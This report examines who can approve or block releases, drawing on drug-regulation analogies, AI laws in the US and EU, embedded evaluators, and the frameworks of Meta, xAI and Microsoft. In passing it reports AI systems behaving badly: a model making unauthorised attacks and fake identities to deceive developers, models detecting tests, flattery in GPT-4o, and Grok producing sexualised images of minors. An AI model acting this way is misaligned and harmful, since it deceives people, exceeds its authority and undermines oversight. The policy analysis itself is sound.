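Requiring sign-off can delay good drugs, and patients can die while they wait. A regulator is less likely to be blamed for such a delay than for approving a harmful drug. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and done consumers more harm than good, though other researchers dispute his estimate. The FDA can also be too permissive. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, although ten of its 11 voting advisers had rejected the main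 evidence that it worked and the other was uncertain. Three advisers resigned in protest.

### Approving each batch of a drug

The US regulation 21 CFR 211.22 requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished products, even after the FDA has approved the drug. The unit also reviews production records for errors. The regulation provides no procedure for a sales director or chief executive to override a rejection, so on paper this is close to the fifth level of authority, a veto without override. But the company hires, pays and can replace the people in the unit.

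The European Union gives the power of sign-off to a named individual. Directive 2001/83/EC requires a drug manufacturer to always have a Qualified Person available, with a relevant university education and normally two years of practical experience. A batch can't go on sale until this person certifies in a register that it meets the law and the terms of the drug's approval. The manufacturer must provide the facilities the Qualified Person needs, and the authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects the job.

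Suppose a factory has finished a €5 million batch that a hospital chain expects on Monday, but a temperature record is missing. The sales director may be furious if the Qualified Person waits for the record, but the Qualified Person can answer that certifying the batch without it would break the law. Nor can the director ask a more cooperative colleague to sign instead if that colleague has no licence to do so.

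This system depends on testing for the right faults. In 2012 a Chinese supplier changed how it made valsartan, an ingredient in blood-pressure pills, and the new process created a probable carcinogen. Nobody noticed until 2018, because the routine tests didn't cover that impurity. Qualified Persons could certify contaminated batches for years without breaking any procedure. OpenAI had the same problem in 2025, when none of its formal tests measured flattery in GPT-4o.

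### Trial monitoring boards

A large drug trial often has a data monitoring board, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who examine the results during the trial. The company and the treating doctors usually don't know which patients are receiving the drug, so the board may be the only group that can see an unusual number of deaths among them. The board can normally only recommend that the company stop the trial.

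Companies take that recommendation seriously. In December 2006 a board monitoring a trial of about 15,000 people found 82 deaths among patients taking Pfizer's new heart drug, torcetrapib, and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial at once and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million. The board had no formal veto, but it had real authority because a company that ignored such a warning would face ruinous lawsuits and questions from the FDA about why the trial had continued.

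AI labs could use similar boards for gradual releases. Outside experts would see reports of misuse and unauthorised behaviour as they came in, and would recommend a halt if these passed a level agreed beforehand. People who had not planned the release would therefore review whether to continue it, though this would not have stopped the spread of the method that OpenAI's agent posted publicly.

### What gives a signature force

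The five kinds of signer differ in how much the law supports them.

| Signer | What the signer judges | Personal liability | Protection from the employer | Who stands behind the signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated employee at an aircraft maker | Whether a design or aircraft meets FAA rules | The FAA can withdraw the employee's powers. | Supervisors face penalties for interference. | The FAA can keep the work or take it back. |
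| Quality staff at a US nuclear plant | Whether work and equipment meet the plant's requirements | Courts can convict staff who deliberately mislead the NRC. | The NRC forbids retaliation for raising safety concerns. | The NRC can shut the plant. |
| Quality unit at a US drug factory | Whether ingredients and batches meet their specifications | Courts can convict responsible managers even if they did not know of a violation. | 21 CFR 211.22 contains no bar on dismissal. | The FDA can inspect the factory and ask a court to seize its drugs. |
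| EU Qualified Person | Whether each batch meets the law and the drug's approval | Authorities can suspend the person. | The directive contains no specific bar on dismissal. | National authorities can inspect the register and withdraw the factory's licence. |
| Trial monitoring board | Whether a trial is still safe and worthwhile | This depends on the contract and national law. | Members do not work for the company. | Regulators can halt the trial. |

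A legal duty probably matters most, because it would let the person who signs off present safety problems in general as legal risks. Ethics workers at technology companies already present their concerns this way where they can. A published standard also helps, as a written release condition does at an AI lab.

Personal liability is less reliable because, although it can make a signer careful, it can also lead junior employees to take the blame for decisions made above them. Mark Forkner, a technical pilot, was the only individual federal prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Any law that makes signers liable should therefore also cover the executives who pressure them, as the 2020 aviation law does.

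Signers have weak protection from dismissal almost everywhere. A law against retaliation may get an engineer compensation years later, but the company will have launched the product by then. Requiring the regulator's consent before a company replaces a signer would help more. Meta's privacy officers already have similar protection from a board committee.

### Applying the model to AI

Suppose a law required each frontier lab to employ a qualified person, approved by a regulator, to certify every major release. That person would certify that testers had enough time with the final version, that the safeguards met a published standard, and that the lab had answered its staff's objections. Releasing the model without the certificate would be an offence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already does part of this job, but under a policy the company can change.

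The lack of agreed tests is a serious difficulty, because an officer who had to certify a general-purpose model as safe would be guessing. A Qualified Person compares a batch of medicine with a specification, but nobody has an equivalent specification for a safe general-purpose model, and even Anthropic's narrower biology tests were inconclusive. Some models also detect that they are being tested, which can make the results less reliable.

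AI also changes much faster than aircraft. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, while the FAA's review of the MAX-7 took almost ten years. A regulator would need a good rule for which updates require a new approval. Both the 737 MAX and the flattering version of GPT-4o were changes to products already in use. The regulator wouldn't need to check each copy of a model, because the copies are identical.

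A regulator would also struggle to find independent experts, since the labs employ many of the people who understand the newest models and can pay them far more than a government can. It would probably have to delegate much of the work to lab employees, as the FAA did at Boeing. If 45 FAA officials could not adequately supervise 1,500 Boeing employees doing delegated work in an industry with long-established standards, a new AI agency with a similar ratio would probably do worse.

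However, the older industries also lacked mature standards when they started. The US government began certifying aircraft types in 1927, when commercial flying was new. Congress required evidence of drug safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. The British streptomycin trial, usually regarded as the first modern randomised drug trial, was published ten years later. American nuclear plants had produced commercial power for more than a decade when the government adopted Appendix B in 1970.

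Requiring approval can also speed up the development of tests, because companies then need them to sell anything. This is a good reason not to wait for a mature science of AI testing before requiring approval. The risks in the meantime are still a concern, since these industries improved many of their rules only after people had died. An AI lab that published a dangerous model's weights could not recall them the way a drug company recalls a batch.

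### Proposals for licensing AI models

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a version of this, with a federal agency that could classify algorithms by their danger and keep the riskiest off the market until it had approved them. The idea became much more prominent in May 2023, when Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain capability level and be able to withdraw the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models.

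In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues discussed licences for releasing the most capable models and possibly for developing them. They also wanted safety standards, reporting to regulators and outside scrutiny, without which a licence would achieve little. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew more directly on medicine in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended several approval points during a model's development and use, with the developer responsible for proving safety. These approvals could also cover a lab's internal use of a model before release.

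The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected in 2023 that licensing would be neither feasible nor effective. They argued that more people could build a given model without a licence as training gets cheaper, and that licensing would concentrate power in the few companies able to get one. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues also questioned whether a government has the expertise to set licence conditions and whether established companies would shape those conditions to keep out competitors. Altman's support for licensing made the concern about established companies understandable.

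The concern about competition is a good reason to exempt small developers and models well behind the frontier, but a weaker reason to exempt the largest labs from all outside approval, since they can afford the paperwork and their models present the new dangers. Cheaper training limits how long a licence can keep a capability from careless people, but even a year's delay could give others time to prepare defences.

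A government could start by requiring the qualified person to certify specific facts rather than overall safety. These would be facts an inspector can check, such as which version the testers used, how long they had it, which required tests the lab skipped and which objections remained unanswered. The regulator could hold a release if the certificate was missing or false, and add pass marks as researchers develop reliable tests. Testers should also be able to contact the regulator directly. Boeing's engineers had no clear way to do this when they were working on the MAX.

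## Adding outside enforcement: laws, regulators and resident evaluators

A lab's safety team that opposes a release and is overruled can get only limited help from outside the company. No American law written for frontier AI lets an official block the release of a dangerous model. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn, but probably only after its release. Since autumn 2026, independent evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they can publish findings but can't stop a release.

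Four laws matter most for launch decisions.

| Law | Whom it mainly covers | Power to stop a launch | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | None | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | Companies offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | The Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
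| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The Commission can order temporary measures in urgent cases. | 6% of worldwide annual revenue |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*).

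Under California's SB 53, a company's framework has to describe how it weighs risks and safeguards when it decides on a release or on extensive internal use. The company chooses its own thresholds, and the law doesn't require a named approver or a veto. But once the company publishes a release condition, it has a legal duty to keep to it. If a lab promises not to release a model until its filters pass a certain test, and the chief executive releases it after the filters fail, California's attorney general could sue. The head of safety could warn the chief executive of that risk before the release.

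A larger penalty would give the warning more weight. The product in the earlier example earned $10 million a week, so it would earn back a $1 million fine in about 17 hours. The duty also gives companies a reason to promise less. The vague approval rules in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote partly to comply with SB 53, may be an example.

SB 53's protection for staff is probably more useful to a safety team. The law bars a developer from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly inform their directors about the reports. But the law gives the attorney general no way to stop a model's release after a tester reports that it is dangerous.

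Legislators in California and New York had earlier passed stricter bills. California's SB 1047 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53.

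The amended RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an office to oversee the companies. Its requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress could still suspend such laws. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

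### The EU's Code of Practice for AI models

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out who in the company should do this. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

The code divides the work much as the three-lines model does. Executives such as the head of research or product are responsible for the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and cannot also run research or product development. Internal auditors check the arrangement, and a board committee or another independent body oversees it. Anthropic would have to give the monitoring role to someone other than Jared Kaplan, who became its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024,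 because he is also its chief science officer.

Signatories also promise to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A rule like that might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, although "enough" is open to interpretation.

A signatory may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it set itself. The monitoring executive has no veto, so the chief executive can still settle a dispute between that executive and the head of product. The company normally has to submit its report on the model to the Commission by the day of release, which gives officials little time to object beforehand.

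The Commission's power to have a model restricted or withdrawn took effect in August 2026. A company that earns €20 billion a year could face a fine of €600 million for refusing to comply. That is a serious threat even to a large lab, and a head of safety could reasonably cite it before a release. But the Commission would first need to find the problem, and for that it would depend heavily on the company's own report.

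### The Digital Services Act

Europe already had firmer rules for social platforms. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to have a compliance department independent of their operations. The head of that department reports directly to the company's management body, such as its board, and can't be dismissed without its approval, so a product chief can't fire the compliance head for objecting. A hostile board still can, so Meta's privacy officers are better protected under their American order.

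The platform must also assess risks once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. This requirement covers far fewer changes than Meta's privacy reviews, but many more kinds of harm, including harm to children and elections.

The Commission enforced the rule quickly in 2024. TikTok had launched a scheme in its TikTok Lite app in France and Spain that gave users vouchers for tasks such as watching videos. On 22 April the Commission opened a case, alleging that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction before launch, and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it two days later. In August it made a binding promise to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently.

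The compliance head didn't have a veto in that case either, and the scheme launched. But the Commission only had to show that a required assessment was missing or inadequate, which is much easier than proving that vouchers had addicted anybody. A similar rule for AI models would let a regulator suspend a release because the lab had skipped a test, without proving that the model was dangerous.

### Federal testing before release

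The US government has asked to see models before release but has not required it. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the government signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Later that month, President Trump called off an event to sign a broader order because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026).

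He signed a revised version on 2 June. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

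This lets the government only advise labs, which is the first of the five levels of authority, and secrecy weakens that advice further. The process for measuring hacking ability is classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents. It had no plans to publish the framework, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Secrecy is reasonable for hacking tests, since publishing one could help attackers or let developers train a model to pass it. But the public can't judge whether a lab has ignored the government's advice without knowing what the government asked for.

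### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order disclaiming any power to license models, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone within hours because, Lawfare explains, it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

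According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the US Commerce Department feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use Anthropic's latest models, and that the models could help with cyberattacks. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and that these weaknesses were minor and also found in other models.

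The order relied on export law. Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, as it has often done for chips sold to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this method works for a chatbot. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a person who sends Fable a question gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce had also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to justify a restriction on foreigners from every country. Lawfare, however, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

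No court settled the question before the suspension ended. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but a week later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. The restriction lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, and users began to regain access on 1 July.

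The government can therefore stop a model in practice, despite the disclaimer in its own order. But it has not published a standard for using that power, so a safety team can't plan around it. An officer who wanted to delay Fable 5 in early June could not have told the chief executive which safeguards would satisfy Commerce, because nobody outside the government knew.

### Evaluators inside the labs

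In September 2026 the White House and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. This resembles the three-lines model with an outsider added. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties, and none of the four layers includes a stated power to stop a release.

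Anthropic had already promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access like an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, as Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

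METR's first results show the value of this access and its limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider without private data could hardly have challenged the company on that point. But METR published its view on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed, and Anthropic had no duty to adopt that view.

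METR released a second study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and which findings depended on them, but readers still have to trust METR on the points where evidence matters most.

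OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Sam Altman promised employee-level access on 12 September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive than that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the pilot on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working on an agreed subject. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

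Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its plan to study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, during training and internal use as well as in tests. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so it can at least tell readers if OpenAI kept something important from it. Transluce has only six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

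Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. But he concludes that the pilot breaks Altman's promise, though it may satisfy the White House accord. That seems right, since a team with six weeks and one subject doesn't have what an employee has.

Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development. Unlike earlier evaluators, resident evaluators work inside the lab, so they might notice such a problem in time to warn the safety team.

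But this arrangement is weaker than bank supervision. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because it has too few staff, too many social ties to the labs, and no authority that Anthropic can't take back. The last objection is the most important. A bank can't remove its supervisor, and the supervisor can call on a regulator with legal powers. METR would risk losing its access if it published something that infuriated Anthropic. A lab could reduce that risk by signing a multi-year contract that only an independent board committee could end early.

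### The case for government decisions

Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that the company should not have been the one to decide. His article, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, appeared in the newsletter Transformer the day after OpenAI announced the delay. A lab earns more if it has the best model on sale, and some users had responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI kept behaving well, a competitor could use the delay to get ahead, and labs that were behind had strong reasons to ignore safety concerns. Jackson wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

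The argument for outside enforcement applies even to a lab with an excellent safety team. A veto inside OpenAI doesn't prevent a careless release by another company, and each careless release puts a lab at a greater disadvantage the next time its safety team vetoes a launch. A rule that held every lab to the same condition would remove part of that disadvantage.

Some labs support outside enforcement, at least in principle. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed giving governments legal authority to block dangerous models, with fines tied to a company's global revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). That article appeared two days before the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's own models. In November Amodei outlined a possible law with compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators,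 and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

### Objections to a government veto

One objection is that governments lack the people to do this well. In April 2026 Transformer described government testing as "broken" in the headline of *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can find serious faults. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, including creating fake identities to deceive software developers. But it published this 25 days after OpenAI released the model.

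A regulator could make better use of a small staff by ruling only on disputes. If a lab's head of safety refused a release, the lab would need the regulator's consent to proceed. Officials would then study a few contested models a year, using the safety team's evidence. This would fail if the chief executive appointed a head of safety who never refused a release, so the regulator would also need some say in the appointment and the right to inspect a sample of approved releases.

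The June suspension makes political misuse a more serious worry. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented and notes that the government gave no public reasons. Some observers suspected that officials were singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. No public evidence proves this, and Commerce may have had a sound reason that it kept secret. Still, a government that can block models without explanation could punish a company for its politics and claim to be acting on safety grounds. Published standards that apply to every lab, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would reduce this danger, though some evidence about hacking would have to stay secret.

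Blocking a model can also slow down defenders. The June order cut off every customer, including any who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software. A more careful rule would hold back general release but let selected defenders use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. Trump's order of 2 June provides for this kind of early access.

The objection about foreign rivals has had the most influence in Washington, and it was Trump's stated reason for rejecting the first draft of his order. In April the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading labs, so a delay of half a year could matter a great deal. A 30-day review would set a lab back much less than it seems to, because the lab can keep training its next model while officials examine the current one. The lab would lose more research time if the rule also covered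 internal use, where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began. A government that wanted to prevent those incidents would have to accept some lost research time or persuade China to accept similar limits.

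## Judging a company from public evidence: Meta, xAI and Microsoft

A regulator can demand a company's internal records, but a customer, job applicant or journalist has to rely on what the company publishes and what its staff disclose. They can still apply the seven questions for judging an arrangement, provided they keep track of how well each answer is supported. An answer is documented if a published rule or a public record supports it, although a published rule shows only what the company has promised to do. An answer is claimed if it rests on the word of the company or of unnamed insiders, and unknown if there is no evidence of either kind.

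### Who approves a model at Meta

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the chief AI officer "or" the director of alignment and risk decides whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. A later passage requires the chief AI officer's approval for deployment and puts the director under that officer's supervision. Neither passage covers what happens if the director refuses and the chief AI officer wants to go ahead. The director would probably lose, which would mean that Meta requires a review but gives the director no veto. Anthropic's policy has a similar gap, but both of the company's known Responsible Scaling Officers were co-founders, while Meta's director is a subordinate.

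The chief AI officer also has a stake in the release. Alexandr Wang, who took that title in 2025, drives AI decisions at Meta and heads the team that builds its new models, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. He and the director also assign each model the risk level that determines which safeguards it needs. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework anonymously, but every report ultimately goes to them and to an internal governance team. Anthropic, by contrast, sends complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member.

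Meta published this framework on 8 April 2026, together with a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported the model's release the same day, and Meta's statement that it had evaluated the model extensively under the updated framework. Outsiders can examine the safety report, but nobody outside Meta saw the new rules until Muse Spark was ready, so Meta could have written them to suit the model. Meta did have an earlier framework, so it didn't develop the model without any rules.

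The New York Times reported in March that a model code-named Avocado had been delayed. No public evidence shows that the director had any part in that delay or has ever stopped a model.

### The chatbot rules Meta's reviewers approved

The framework covers catastrophes involving chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Meta's best-known AI safety failure was outside these categories. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behaviour for Meta's chatbots. It allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Several Meta departments and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

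Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. That explanation is hard to accept because several departments had approved the document, although a reviewer could miss a few lines in 200 pages.

Sign-off protects users only if the reviewers apply a sensible standard, so an outsider who checked only whether Meta had a sign-off process would have rated it too highly. Each department may also have checked only its own subject, with the lawyers asking whether the rules were legal and the engineers asking whether the software could follow them. A company can reduce this risk by making one reviewer responsible for the overall effect on a particular group, such as children, and by showing that reviewer real conversations as well as the written rules.

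Meta's current framework would not necessarily have caught the problem, because romantic chat with a child isn't among the catastrophic risks it covers. Meta says it also requires a risk review for new launches across the company, which should cover such chats. But Meta's plan to automate most of its privacy and risk reviews makes it harder to assess whether this happens in practice.

### The missing decision-maker at xAI

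Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, merged with X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined business on 2 February 2026, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026). SpaceX listed its shares in June, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI*. Social Media Today describes the renamed AI business, SpaceXAI, as a division of SpaceX. The platform and the AI model on it, Grok, therefore belong to the same company, so a safety team that wanted to delay a Grok feature on X would have no independent platform to appeal to.

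xAI's framework has become firmer in one way and vaguer in another. To be released under the version dated 30 December 2025 (xAI, 2025), a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test that pressured it to lie. These conditions were lenient. A model could answer 400 out of 10,000 restricted questions, lie in 49% of the test cases, and still pass. The company could also decide that a release's expected benefits outweighed the risks found by a particular test.

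In the version effective 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if it has determined that the serious risks are acceptable, which is a real precondition. But this version no longer includes either figure, and it doesn't identify who makes the determination. It makes "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks but doesn't give their names or job titles. The December version also made these owners responsible for periodic audits, which was weak because they would have been checking their own work. The June version drops that duty and refers only to continuing legal and compliance reviews.

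### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. On 28 December it posted an image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16 in sexualised clothing. Grok's account later posted an apology, but a chatbot's output isn't a company's explanation, and the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Two days after the image appeared, xAI finished the December version of its framework, which doesn't cover sexual images.

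xAI had plenty of warning about sexual content in Grok. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025) reports that Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former workers in September 2025 and found that xAI had built "sexy" and "unhinged" modes into Grok. The Washington Post later reported that safety staff at X had repeatedly told management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. According to heise online's *Media report*, the Post's sources also said that xAI's own safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while competitors had several dozen. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes a waiver in which xAI asked some staff to agree to work with sexual material. Insiders blamed Musk's wish to make Grok more popular.

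These sources are mostly anonymous, so their account of Musk's motives is unconfirmed. Their account of the warnings fits what happened, and it closely resembles what Twitter's safety staff went through before Musk launched paid badges in 2022.

On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation by Grok to paying users, although anyone could still use the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The limit probably reduced the number of images, but it did not stop paying users. Five days later the company announced that it had blocked all users on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. When Reuters tested the restrictions, Grok's public account produced fewer such images, but the chatbot still made them on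 request, even after reporters told it that the subjects were vulnerable or would be humiliated.

Governments had acted by then. India gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing about the images or risk losing its legal immunity for users' posts. Some countries banned the chatbot, according to Landers, Cuevas and Craig. California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations in January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, also opened one and was still publishing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026). These investigations could lead to large penalties, but all of them began after the harm. The January restrictions are good evidence that public and official pressure can change Grok, but they don't show that xAI's safety staff can change it.

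### Microsoft's executives and the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's newer rules, is clearer than xAI's about who decides. Staff test a model for five dangerous capabilities, including hacking and help with weapons, and rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. If the risk is high or critical, they add safeguards and test again. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't bring the risk down to medium. The "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision after receiving a recommendation.

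Microsoft's condition for pausing is definite and doesn't depend on competitors. But the company has not yet set risk levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation, so a reviewer worried about either would have no threshold to cite. The framework also leaves out which executives decide, whether they have sales targets, and who could reverse their decision. A delegate could be an independent safety specialist or the product's manager.

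Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI said in 2023 approves either company's deployment of models above a certain capability. On paper, this gave the board sign-off authority, with the unusual advantage that each company could object to a launch planned by the other.

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. The New York Times published the allegation in June 2024, citing former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, but acknowledged after publication that it had used the early GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to stop the wider launch of the new Bing after learning of the test. Keach Hagey reported that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the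 missing approval when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

Microsoft could reasonably regard a small trial as less dangerous than a full launch but, as with Google's preview of Bard, someone other than the staff running the trial should decide whether it needs approval. The failure was also partly technical, because someone could turn the model on for users without the board's agreement. A company can prevent this by making its launch software require a recorded approval before giving any outside user access to a new model.

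The February 2026 framework doesn't mention the joint board, and it is unclear whether the board still exists. The framework also might not have covered the India test. It applies to Microsoft's own most advanced models, and to other companies' models when Microsoft retrains them with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Putting OpenAI's model into a search engine with little retraining would probably fall under Microsoft's general AI rules instead.

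### Ratings of the labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an alternative for people who don't want to read the frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3. Meta scored 1.32, a D+, and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI scored 0.65, an F, and fell from fourth to seventh. The Index doesn't rate Microsoft.

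Launch authority has no separate grade. Decision-making is one of six topics under "risk governance", which is one of four indicators in the grade for safety frameworks. The experts choose how much weight to give each indicator, so a company could make up for a missing decision-maker with a good description of biological threats. xAI got a D for its framework even though the reviewers found no defined decision-making authority in it. The written comments are more useful than the grades for judging launch authority. For instance, the reviewers object that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

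*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates companies more mechanically, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Fixed weights make it easier to see why a company got its score. But the Index takes its framework indicators from SaferAI, a research group whose staff also helped devise the method behind the 65 criteria. Agreement between the two ratings is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ratings would be.

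Any rating of documents can also go out of date quickly. The Index scored xAI on its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, which the company had replaced five months before the Index stopped collecting evidence. The mistake probably made little difference to the finding on decision-making, because the later versions don't identify a decision-maker either. METR's comparison from December 2025 also covers texts that Meta, xAI and Microsoft have since replaced.

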